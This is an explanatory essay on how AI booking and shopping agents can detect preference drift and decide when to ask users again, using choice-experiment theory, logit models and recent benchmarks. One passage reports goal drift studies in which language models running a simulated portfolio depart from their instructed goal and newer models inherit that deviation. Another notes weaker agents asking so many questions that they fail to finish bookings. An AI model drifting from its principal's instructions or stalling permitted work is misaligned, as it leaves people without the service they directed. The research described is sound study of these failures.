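# How an AI agent should ask again about preferences that have changed: question design from choice experiments

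## Preference models, drift and the choice experiment

Re-elicitation means asking a person again about preferences that an AI agent has already learned, so that the agent can correct its model of them. The person the agent acts for is the principal. Any agent that shops, books or schedules for a principal over months needs re-elicitation, because it relies on what the principal once said or chose, and at some point its choices stop suiting them. Every question takes the principal's time, so the agent has reason to ask few and choose them well. Market researchers, economists and statisticians have worked on much the same design problem for decades, under the names conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments, mostly to learn what customers, patients or voters want.

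A preference model can consist of just two numbers. Suppose an agent that books flights has learned from its principal's earlier choices that each extra $100 of fare lowers a flight's appeal by 1.0, and each extra hour of travel lowers it by 0.4. The units of appeal are arbitrary, but the ratio between the numbers implies that saving an hour is worth $40 to the principal. Flight A costs $300 and takes 10 hours, and flight B costs $500 and takes 5 hours. B saves five hours for an extra $200, or $40 an hour, so the two flights tie under this model.

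Many assistants built on language models don't store a table of numbers like this. They keep notes about the user, or a long conversation history, and work out the trade-offs when a choice comes up, so their weights are implicit in what they book.

### How a model stops fitting

Drift is a growing mismatch between the agent's model and the principal's preferences, whichever of the two has changed. The simplest cause is a change in the principal. A traveller who has just had a child may come to value an hour at home twice as highly, which would move the time weight from −0.4 to −0.8. *EvoArena* (2026), a test of agent memory, gives its simulated users up to five successive changes in a preference, and lists new experiences, changed constraints, new routines and context as causes. Such changes can be partial. One simulated user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives up spicy food and pork and starts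 to like Cantonese cooking and durian, but still wants a rating of at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. The user's history is invented, so it isn't evidence of how real people change, but it illustrates why an agent shouldn't discard a whole model when one part of it fails.

Current assistants tend to miss changes of this sort. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, sort remembered preferences into established ones, uncertain ones (later remarks have made them doubtful) and revised ones (newer evidence has replaced them). They showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. For established preferences, 90.4% of the votes went to a reply that simply acted on the preference. For uncertain ones that share fell to 8.5%, and most of the other votes split almost evenly between checking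 the preference, asking for missing information and offering options without committing. Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, mostly kept acting on the old preference, which was the dominant strategy in 59% of their replies under uncertainty and in 52% after a revision. Yet when given four candidate replies, two of them suitable, the same models picked a suitable one more than 80% of the time, so they could recognise when to ask even though they usually didn't. Language models generated the test conversations, with preference changes at planned points, and real principals' preferences are likely to change less tidily.

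The principal's preferences may also have stayed the same while the agent's working objective shifted. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original instructed goal over time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes this from a decline in accuracy, since the agent may act as competently as before but pursue a different goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models run a simulated stock portfolio under an instruction to maximise profit, while messages inside the simulation pressed them towards low-emission stocks. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, deviated from the instruction over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a portfolio in which GPT-4o-mini had already deviated, several continued to do so, and only GPT-5.1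 reliably followed the instruction across all the variants. A booking agent that moves to a newer model and keeps the old conversation history is in a similar position. Even the order in which a request lists two wishes may lead a shopping agent to infer a priority, as Li, Epperson and colleagues found in *CAVEAT* (2026).

When an agent's behavior has drifted, asking the principal again is often the wrong fix. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents failures in which the agent has the current fact in its context but acts on an outdated one. Such an agent would fail to use a new answer too. If the original instruction is still available, the agent can reread it without taking any of the principal's time.

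An observer can't easily tell from an agent's behaviour alone whose preferences it is following. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) models an agent that follows the principal's utilities with probability α and its own with probability 1 − α. Given at least four options, an analyst who sees only the agent's choices can generally recover both sets of utilities, but not which set belongs to whom, because exchanging the two sets and replacing α with 1 − α produces identical choices. Choices made by the principal show which set is whose, which is a good reason to ask the person when the agent's log isn't enough.

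Some mismatches occur even though the person's preferences haven't changed. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which compares written instructions with observed choices as ways of briefing an agent, gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveller disliked long layovers all along but left this out of the instruction. The flight model above gives layover hours the same weight as hours in the air, so re-estimating its two weights won't capture the dislike. The model needs a third weight, for layovers, and the agent has to find out that it is missing.

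### What is different about asking again

In a first interview, the interviewer doesn't yet know the person's preferences, and the person has agreed to be interviewed. In small conjoint studies, each respondent gets 16 to 32 cards, each describing a complete product, sorts them into groups, and then rates every card from 0 to 100. Someone who has just asked an agent for a flight to Denver hasn't agreed to an interview like that.

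The agent already has an old model of the principal's preferences, most of which may still be right, and usually some evidence of where it fails, such as a cancelled booking, a complaint or a passing remark. It has to interpret that evidence carefully. The shopping agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) passes each piece of feedback to a language model, which looks for phrases such as "changed my mind about" or "no longer like" and is instructed to ignore conditional preferences, such as liking something when tired. A check like this catches changes that people announce. If a principal starts booking faster flights without mentioning it, the agent has to infer the change from those bookings, which requires a model of how preferences produce choices.

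### Conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments

*Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) traces the idea of measuring trade-offs by questionnaire to 1931, when the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed it to the Econometric Society. He suggested that a researcher might ask how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. At the meeting, the economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch doubted that such answers could predict what people do in markets, and economists made little use of the method for about forty years. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a theory of when a ranking of combinations can be represented by separate values for their parts. Marketing researchers led by Paul Green turned this theory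 into a practical survey technique around 1970.

An attribute is a feature on which options differ, such as price, and a level is a value it can take, such as $300. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, including an annual fee with six levels from $0 to $100. The attributes had 35 levels in all, which combine into 186,624 possible cards. The researchers selected 64 of these so that they could separate the effect of each level from the others, and asked each respondent to rate eight. They used the ratings to estimate part-worths, which are the weights of each attribute or level in a person's answers. The appeal of any card, including one that nobody had seen, is then the sum of its part-worths.

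In its full form, the method gives every level its own part-worth, so the step from $0 to $10 may matter more than the step from $80 to $100. The flight agent's single weight per $100 is a simpler, linear version. Both versions add up separate weights. If an extra hour hurts more in a cramped seat than in a comfortable one, that sum will misjudge both flights. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, object that the small designs common in conjoint studies assume additivity and can't be used to test it.

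In early conjoint studies, respondents ranked or rated the alternatives. In 1983 Jordan Louviere, George Woodworth and David Hensher introduced choice tasks, which are more like shopping because the respondent picks one item from a short menu. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes the usual layout as a table with a column for each alternative and a row for each attribute. Flights A and B make up a choice task with two alternatives and two attributes.

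Marketing researchers call this choice-based conjoint analysis, while health economists and many others call it a discrete choice experiment. Louviere, Flynn and Carson insist that the two are different. They argue that conjoint measurement is a theory about the behaviour of numbers and has no account of error, while discrete choice experiments rest on a theory of how people choose. When a principal gives a surprising answer, an agent needs an account of error to judge whether the preference has changed or the answer was a mistake.

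### The logit model and response error

Random utility theory, which also goes back to Thurstone, supplies that account. It splits the utility of an option into a systematic part, here the sum of the part-worths, and a random part that covers everything the model leaves out. The person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. An observer who knows only the systematic parts can therefore predict the probability of a choice and no more. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities take a simple form that Daniel McFadden developed into the multinomial logit model. With U_A and U_B as the systematic utilities of two options,

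P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B))).

Only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

For the flight agent, U_A = −1.0 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −7 and U_B = −1.0 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = −7, so the model predicts that the principal will choose each flight half the time. If the time weight has moved from −0.4 to −0.8, U_A falls to −11 and U_B only to −9, and the principal chooses B 88% of the time. One booking of B is weak evidence of the change, because the principal is less than twice as likely to choose B under the new weight as under the old.

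The same formula can be fitted to an agent's choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fits a logit model to the purchases of AI shopping agents and finds that their choices respond much more strongly to price when a line tells them the user is price-sensitive. Even if an agent has no explicit preference weights, a developer can estimate the weights its choices imply and compare them with the principal's.

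Written in full, the logit model multiplies every utility by a scale parameter µ, which is large when the random part is small. *Derivation of the logit model*, a course note by Bierlaire, shows that analysts can estimate only the product of µ and each weight from choices, so by convention they set µ to 1. Every estimated weight, or part-worth, is therefore relative to response error, the share of an answer that comes from inattention, haste or difficulty. A principal who skims the questions in a taxi will produce smaller weights on everything and look like someone who cares less about everything.

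| Weight per $100 | Weight per hour | Value of an hour | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.4 | $40 | 50% |
| −1.0 | −0.8 | $80 | 88% |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | $80 | 73% |
| 0 | −0.4 | no upper limit | 88% |

The weights in the third row are half those in the second. They could belong to the same traveller answering with twice the noise, or to one who cares as much as ever about hours but half as much about money. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) point out that, for differences between people, no model of this family can separate scale from the other reasons why a person's weights might rise or fall together, although many published papers claimed to have done it. Ratios of weights are safer to compare because µ cancels. The value of an hour is $80 in both rows, so an agent that compares its old and new models by such ratios won't mistake a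 principal's hurried answers for indifference.

In the last row, the traveller's employer has started paying for the tickets. An agent can't distinguish this traveller from the one with the new child by offering flights A and B, since both choose B 88% of the time. It would learn more from offering a 6-hour flight at $300 and a 5-hour flight at $900, because the parent almost always takes the cheaper one, while the traveller on expenses takes the faster one about 60% of the time.

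### One person instead of an average

Most surveys of this kind aim to describe a population. Political scientists typically report average marginal component effects, which measure how much a given level of an attribute changes the chance that respondents choose a profile, averaged over the respondents and the other attributes. An average can fail to match any individual's preferences. For example, if half of all travellers value an hour at $40 and half at $80, a booking agent that assumes $60 will be wrong for all of them.

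Models of single people are rare because each respondent answers so few questions. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, mention an academic study that put several thousand pairs to one person to model their choice of colours. The usual solution is what they call top-down modelling, in which the analyst estimates how preferences vary across a population and then uses a person's few choices to locate that person within it. Their own bottom-up method collects more from each task, by asking for the worst option as well as the best, and fits each person separately. With enough answers and correct assumptions, the two methods should agree. With few answers, the top-down estimate depends heavily on the assumed population and will be wrong if that assumption is wrong. An agent that has worked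 for one principal for a year can also start from that person's own earlier choices.

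## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Suppose a principal chose the cheaper of two flights in March, then chose the faster one in September when offered the same two flights. The preference may have changed, or one of the choices may have been a mistake. If the agent updates its model because of a mistake, the model gets worse, but if it ignores a real change, it will keep booking the wrong flights. It could ask the principal, but the reply may also be a mistake. So the agent first needs some idea of how often people contradict themselves when their preferences haven't changed.

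### How often people contradict themselves

Survey researchers measure this as test-retest reliability, by asking the same person the same question twice and counting how often the answers match. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) did this for choice tasks in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. They ran thirteen surveys with 9,472 respondents and repeated eight published political science experiments, on subjects such as immigration, housing developments and climate agreements. In the repeated experiments, respondents answered five tasks, then answered the first one again with its two options swapped left to right.

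The new averages were close to the published ones, but individual respondents were much less consistent. They chose the same option both times in 77% of cases on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight experiments. Choosing at random would give 50%. Everyone counted had passed an attention check. The two questions were only moments apart, so real changes of mind can't explain much of the inconsistency. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

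The error rate follows from the agreement rate. Let τ be the chance that an answer is the opposite of what the person prefers. Two answers match if both are right, which has probability (1 − τ)², or if both are wrong, which has probability τ². Therefore

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

Clayton and colleagues use 75% as a round figure for agreement. This gives τ ≈ 0.15, so about 15% of answers misreport the preference. The disagreement rate is higher, at 25%, because an error in either answer alone makes the two differ. The formula gives error rates between 11% and 16% for the eight individual experiments.

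The derivation assumes that the two errors are independent. If a principal misreads the same column of the table both times, the two wrong answers agree, and the true error rate is higher than the formula gives. The derivation also treats τ as constant. To check this, the researchers measured reliability for 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples. The unreliable pairs in one sample were mostly different from those in the other (the correlation was 0.23, which could be chance). Differences between types of respondent were much more consistent across the samples, with a correlation of 0.85, and younger, male and non-white respondents often contradicted themselves more. So 15% is a reasonable starting guess for a new principal, but it may be far from the true rate for a particular one.

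People answer simpler questions more consistently. Respondents who took a survey twice, about a week apart, repeated their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy 86.7% to 97.4% of the time, compared with 79.5% for choice tasks on the same subjects. By the same formula, the ordinary questions have an error rate of 1% to 7%. But they don't show how people make trade-offs, which is usually what a booking agent needs to know.

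### When a reversal means a change

Suppose that before seeing any new answer, the agent puts the chance that the principal's true answer has flipped at 10%. If it hasn't flipped, the old and new answers disagree 25% of the time. If it has, they disagree 75% of the time, because two correct answers now differ and so do two wrong ones. A reversal is therefore three times as likely after a change as without one, so by Bayes' rule each reversal triples the odds of a change, which start at 1 to 9. One reversal makes the odds 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of a change, so it is still three times as likely that nothing has changed. A second reversal makes them 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third makes them 27 to 9, or 75%.

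These numbers hold only if the agent has three separate pairs of old and new answers about the same preference. If it repeats one task and compares every reply with a single answer from March, one slip in March could account for all the reversals. The chance that the preference has changed then rises much more slowly and never passes 40%.

| Reversals in a row | Chance of a change, separate pairs of answers | Chance of a change, one old answer | Chance that the principal now prefers the new choice, one old answer |
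|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% | 98% |

Only the last column matters for the next booking. It assumes that either option was equally likely to be the preferred one before March. After three consistent replies, the agent knows which flight to book, even though it can't tell whether the principal has changed or was misunderstood all along.

Repeated answers are weaker evidence when their errors are correlated, so three answers given on the same exhausted evening count for less than three from different weeks. The agent also can't count the same evidence twice. If it raised its estimated probability of a change to 10% because the principal cancelled a booking, it can't also treat the cancellation as the first reversal. An agent that monitors many preferences should also expect false alarms. If it checks forty unchanged preferences once each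 against an old answer, it should see about ten reversals.

A constant error rate is least plausible when the options are almost equally attractive. In the logit model, a principal who is indifferent between two flights picks each half the time, so the old and new answers disagree half the time even if the principal's preferences haven't changed. The strongest evidence comes from a choice where the old and new weights make opposite answers very likely. With the flight agent's original weights, the principal would pay $600 to save ten hours 12% of the time, compared with 88% if the time weight has doubled. If the principal accepts once, the odds that the weight has doubled rise about sevenfold.

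### Repeated moral judgments

Studies of moral judgment have followed the same people for longer, and they support the point about close calls. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and number of dependents. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The analyses included only 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

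In the second study, participants kept to their usual choice more than 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient. On the three contested pairs, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. This measure is more comparable to the 15% error rate than to the 25% disagreement rate. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but two of their answers taken at random disagree 32% of the time. Answers were also less stable when the participant's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Clayton and colleagues didn't find unreliable pairs of this kind, but they averaged over respondents, and a pair that is close for one person may be easy for another.

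Participants don't seem to have answered inconsistently because they were rushing. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one of the contested pairs. They also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Asking "Are you sure?" straight after an answer would therefore catch few of these inconsistencies.

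The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, random forests, a common prediction method, agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs when they came from different sessions of the same participant over two weeks. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on answers from a fixed rule, the models still agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement would therefore have appeared with perfectly consistent people, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. An agent that refits its model every month and compares the versions will find apparent drift for the same reason, even if the person's preferences haven't changed.

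*Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, separates the two kinds of instability. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney choices within two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The models fitted to each participant's sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures and found that about three quarters were steady on both or unsteady on both. Another 55 people gave inconsistent answers while their fitted weights stayed about the same, which looks like noise, and 49 gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs while their weights shifted.

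Predictions were least accurate for the people who were unsteady on both. For one kind of individually trained model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for the steadiest group. In three of four comparisons, the error rate also rose with the number of questions since training.

Some participants came to rely on fewer features from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system should ignore the shift, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should adapt to it. A system can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, however many it observes, so the researchers conclude that it must also learn people's reasons. This gives an agent with one principal a reason to ask what has changed as well as which flight they prefer. The kidney choices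 were hypothetical and unfamiliar to the lay participants, so a frequent flyer's view of layovers may well be steadier.

### What an answer is worth

Doubt about a preference isn't enough to justify a question. The answer has to be able to change what the agent does, and the improvement has to be worth more than the interruption. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a rule for agents built on language models. Let b be the agent's current beliefs about what the principal wants, and V(b) the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. If the principal gives answer y to question q, the beliefs become b_y. The value of the question is

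VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b),

the average quality of the decision after hearing the answer, minus its quality without asking. The agent subtracts a cost c for each question and asks the one with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

The flight agent can do this calculation in dollars. Suppose flight A costs $300 and now takes 9 hours instead of 10, while flight B still costs $500 and takes 5 hours. The agent estimates a 50% chance that the principal's time weight has doubled from $40 to $80 an hour.

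- At $40 an hour, A costs $300 + 9 × $40 = $660 in money and time together, and B costs $500 + 5 × $40 = $700. A is better by $40.
- At $80 an hour, A costs $1,020 and B costs $900. B is better by $120.

Averaged over the two cases, A costs $840 and B costs $800, so the agent books B if it doesn't ask. Half the time this is a mistake that costs $40, an average loss of $20. A perfect answer would prevent that loss, so it is worth $20.

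Now suppose the answer is wrong 15% of the time. If the principal indicates that the weight has doubled, the agent books B, as it would have anyway. If the principal indicates that nothing has changed, the agent switches to A. Switching gains $40 with probability 85% and loses $120 with probability 15%, an average gain of $16. The principal gives this answer half the time, so the question is worth $8. At an error rate of 25%, the expected gains and losses cancel, so the question is worth nothing.

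| Chance that the time weight doubled | Flight booked without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | $6 | $0 |
| 10% | A | $12 | $4.80 |
| 25% | either | $30 | $21 |
| 50% | B | $20 | $8 |
| 75% | B | $10 | $0 |

The question is worth most at 25%, although the agent is least certain at 50%. Booking A by mistake is three times as bad as booking B by mistake, so the better choice switches at 25%. An agent that started at 10% and then saw one reversal on this trade-off would be at exactly 25%. In the top and bottom rows, a noisy answer is worth nothing because neither reply would be convincing enough to change the booking.

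The wording of the question affects the error rate. If the random part of the logit model is all response error, a principal whose weights haven't changed would still pick B over A 40% of the time, so the answer to "A or B?" is too unreliable a sign that the weight has doubled to justify a switch. Offering to save ten hours for $600 produces a misleading answer only 12% of the time, and asking that question is worth about $10. If the random part instead includes things the principal really wants today, such as an early arrival, asking "A or B?" and booking whichever option the principal picks makes sense for this one trip.

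The agent should weigh these amounts against the cost of interrupting the principal. At $40 to $80 an hour, a minute spent reading and answering costs the principal about $1, so even the noisy answer is worth more than it costs here. A question that interrupts a meeting costs more, and so does the fifth question in a week, since people tire of repeated requests. If the worst mistake in a lunch order would cost 50 cents, the agent should order without asking.

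The benefit of asking is larger when one answer applies to several bookings. Over ten trips with the same options, the perfect answer is worth $200 and the noisy one $80, for a single interruption. These figures are upper limits because the preference may change again before the tenth trip, or the principal may complain after the first wrong booking, in which case asking has prevented only one mistake.

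Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate everything in the formula. It estimates the probability of each possible intention, then re-estimates those probabilities for each possible reply to a closed question, as if it had received that reply. They tested this on a guessing game with animals, medical diagnosis (where a correct answer earned ten times as much), an online shop and flights. In the flight task, the agent saw a user's five earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across all the tasks and several levels of question cost, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of the alternatives was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, which ignores how serious a mistake would be.

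The researchers chose the value for the burden of a question themselves, and nobody has measured that burden for real principals in these tasks. The rule also evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. It counts only the benefit to the current task. An agent that will book trips for the same person all year should include the benefit to later trips, and would then ask somewhat more questions.

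### When the answer arrives

A good question loses value if it comes late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point while the agent worked. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the missing piece was the goal, agents using office and web tools solved 40% of tasks if they never received it, 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they received it at the 30% mark. By the 70% mark, receiving the goal no longer helped.

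Answers about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful for about the first half of the task. After that, they could do harm. Agents solved 25% of these tasks when the information arrived near the end, against 33% when it never came. Answers about missing rules stayed useful for longer. In code repair, they still helped at the 90% mark, when agents solved 68% of tasks, against 56% without them. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks.

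On their own, the models didn't ask early. In 100 sessions each of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The missing information was part of a task, not a changed preference, but a booking agent commits itself in the same way. Once it has paid for a non-refundable ticket, learning that the principal now cares more about time can help only with the next trip.

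### What people want an agent to do

The value-of-information rule doesn't account for whether people like being asked. Dey and colleagues collected human votes on replies that used five strategies, which give some indication. The votes split as follows for established, uncertain and revised preferences.

| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
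| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjusts to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Fewer than 5% of votes went to a reply that asked a question when the preference was established, compared with 55% when it was uncertain. Even after newer evidence had replaced the preference, 45% of votes went to a question and 26% to a reply that simply went along with the change. So people seem to want an assistant to check before acting on an apparent change of mind, which is consistent with the calculations on reversals.

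Offering options drew about a quarter of the votes in both doubtful states. For a booking agent, this can mean showing flights A and B side by side and letting the principal pick. This is effectively a choice task, but the principal may see it as a service rather than an interruption.

The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so an unnecessary question took them only a moment to read. They also judged only written replies, not actions. A principal in a hurry may want fewer questions than these votes suggest, and one whose agent is about to spend $500 may want more.

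### Why models rarely ask

Dey and colleagues tested eight models and found that they recognised suitable replies better than they wrote them, especially when a preference was uncertain. When the preference was established, the models chose a suitable reply from a list 90% of the time and wrote one 83% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose a suitable reply 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. After a revision, the figures were 84% and 48%. GPT-5.4 was the best at writing suitable replies, doing so 62% of the time under uncertainty and 68% after a revision.

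The models were able to ask and to check, and when the researchers told them which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. But they failed to pick the strategy on their own, and better prompts didn't fix this. An accurate record of the user's preference history made almost no difference. Worked examples raised the share of suitable replies by 4.7% after the user revised a preference, but lowered it by 3.4% for established preferences. Several of the prompts just made the models more cautious everywhere, which would annoy a principal whose preferences haven't changed.

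Tests on four open models suggest a reason. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which of the three states the preference was in 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But strengthening or removing that signal barely changed the choice of strategy, so the models didn't seem to use the information when choosing one. Training worked better than prompting. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for bringing the strategy represented inside the model closer to the human votes raised it to 65.5%.

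Prompting also failed in *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents shop or plan trips for a simulated user. It has 100 scenarios for each domain and mixes four kinds of preference. Some are firm but unstated, and some are flexible. Others can't be met, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. The fourth kind doesn't exist until something triggers it. For example, a user looking for running shoes learns that some have carbon-fibre plates and realises they want that feature.

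Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models, all from 2025 or earlier, but satisfied every preference in only 29% of shop scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. The models did well on preferences that were merely unstated and worst on the triggered ones, where scores in the shop ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 out of 1. The researchers also made the agents decide explicitly, at every step, whether an uncertainty was worth raising with the user. The stronger models behaved much as before, but the weaker ones asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and the share of trips that Llama 3.1 finished booking fell from 96% to 23%.

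General questions can fail to uncover triggered preferences. The simulated user in *ACCORD* deflects such questions and reveals a triggered preference only when the agent mentions the relevant feature. Real people are less strict, but a traveller who has never thought about layovers can't report a view on them. Showing the traveller an itinerary with a nine-hour layover would reveal the preference faster than a general question would.

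The calculation of whether to ask also assumes that the agent will make good use of the answer, and present agents often don't. If an agent wouldn't act on the answer, the question is worth nothing to the principal. *VitaBench 2.0* follows 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, some of which appear, disappear or shift between tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about half of the tasks with the whole history in view, and 34% of them in all four attempts. Scores were lower on tasks where the agent had to notice that something was missing and then ask or look it up, averaging 27 for the Claude models, against 46 on the ordinary personal tasks. Even when the researchers gave the models the user's true preferences, which is more than any question could achieve, the Claude models reached only 51 and the DeepSeek models 53.

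### Confidently out of date

An agent can follow the value-of-information rule perfectly and still never ask. If it rules out any change in the user's preferences, no answer it considers possible would alter what it does, so every question has a value of zero. The experiments in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* produced this failure. The agents fetched things around a home or office, or chose products in a shop, for simulated users. After the agents had learned each user's preferences, the researchers swapped in a user with different ones, let the agents learn again, and tested them on new tasks without feedback.

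| What the agent could learn from | Success after the change, household and office | Success after the change, shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after mistakes | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the home and office, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse than one that remembered nothing. It saw no ambiguity in its notes, so it rarely asked, even though it was systematically wrong. Corrections reached the agent whether or not it had doubts. In the shop, asking beforehand helped, but less than corrections did.

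The researchers support this with a proof. Suppose the preferences switch K times and the agent's notes never look ambiguous. An agent that receives no corrections then makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks, while one that updates at the first error after each switch makes about K mistakes. The second result assumes that the user objects to every wrong action and is always right. Real users contradict themselves perhaps 15% of the time and often don't bother to complain, so an agent that rewrote its notes after every remark would record their errors as well as real changes in their preferences. A correction also comes only after a mistake, which can cost hundreds of dollars if the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

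The agent can avoid some of those mistakes by always assigning some probability to a change. Suppose, for illustration, it assumes that the time weight has a 2% chance of doubling in any month. With flights A and B, a reply that is wrong 15% of the time becomes worth something once the chance of a doubling passes about 5.6%, which happens after three months without news. After six months the chance is about 11%, and the question is worth around $6 for a single booking, even though the principal has said and done nothing to suggest a change.

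## Which earlier answers still count

The agent has to combine each new answer with its prior, the probability distribution it held over the part-worths before that answer arrived. For the flight agent, the prior can be a best guess for each part-worth and a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the guess is. After a year of bookings the standard deviations are small, so one new answer barely changes the guesses. If the agent discards the old answers, it learns quickly but has to ask again about preferences that never changed. It can instead keep the old answers and raise some of the standard deviations, choosing which ones and by how much.

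Say the old answers put the money weight at −1.0 per $100, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the time weight at −0.4 per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The model also gives extra legroom a weight of 0.5, which makes it worth $50. The agent now offers to save ten hours for $600, and the principal accepts, which had a 12% chance under the old weights. With a normal (bell-shaped) prior and the logit model, the most probable new weights are

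new weights = old weights + Σx(1 − P).

Here x is the difference between the chosen and rejected options (6 hundred dollars more, 10 hours less), Σ contains the prior variances, and P is the probability of the principal's choice under the new weights. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to its variance. The table shows the result when the agent first multiplies some of the standard deviations by five.

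| What the agent widens | Money weight | Time weight | Value of an hour | Value of legroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.95 | −0.41 | $43 | $53 |
| Time only | −0.97 | −0.59 | $61 | $51 |
| Money and time | −0.64 | −0.50 | $78 | $78 |

If the principal has just had a child and an hour is now worth $80, the agent in the first row has hardly changed its estimate. Widening only the time weight moves the estimate halfway to $80 after one answer. Widening both weights gets closest to $80, but partly because the agent wrongly infers that the principal cares much less about money. It would then pay $70 for legroom that is still worth $50. Widening only the time weight would have been the mistake if, instead, the principal's employer had started paying for the tickets.

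### When every old answer counts in full

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated a learner that makes no allowance for changing preferences. Their simulated people compared pairs of cases with five or ten features, weighting the features randomly and making no errors. Each person answered up to 50 comparisons and changed preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 of them. Some people simplified, keeping only their most important feature or one picked at random. Others started with one feature and came to weigh them all. The most drastic change replaced all the weights with new random ones.

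The researchers compared three ways of picking questions. One was to pick them at random. The version-space method was to fit a boundary between "prefers the first option" and "prefers the second" to the answers so far, then ask about a pair close to that boundary. The Bayesian method was to keep a distribution over possible preferences and ask the question expected to reveal the most about them. Under all three, the learner fitted a linear model to every answer so far, weighting old and new answers equally. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 other comparisons and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

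Before the change, both active methods beat random questions. With five features and an early simplification, the Bayesian method beat random questions again within ten more comparisons on average, while the version-space method took longer. After a complete switch with five features, the Bayesian method took up to 20 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the simulation, and sometimes did worse. Both methods recovered well from milder changes and beat random questions when people dropped all but their four most important features or expanded from four to all.

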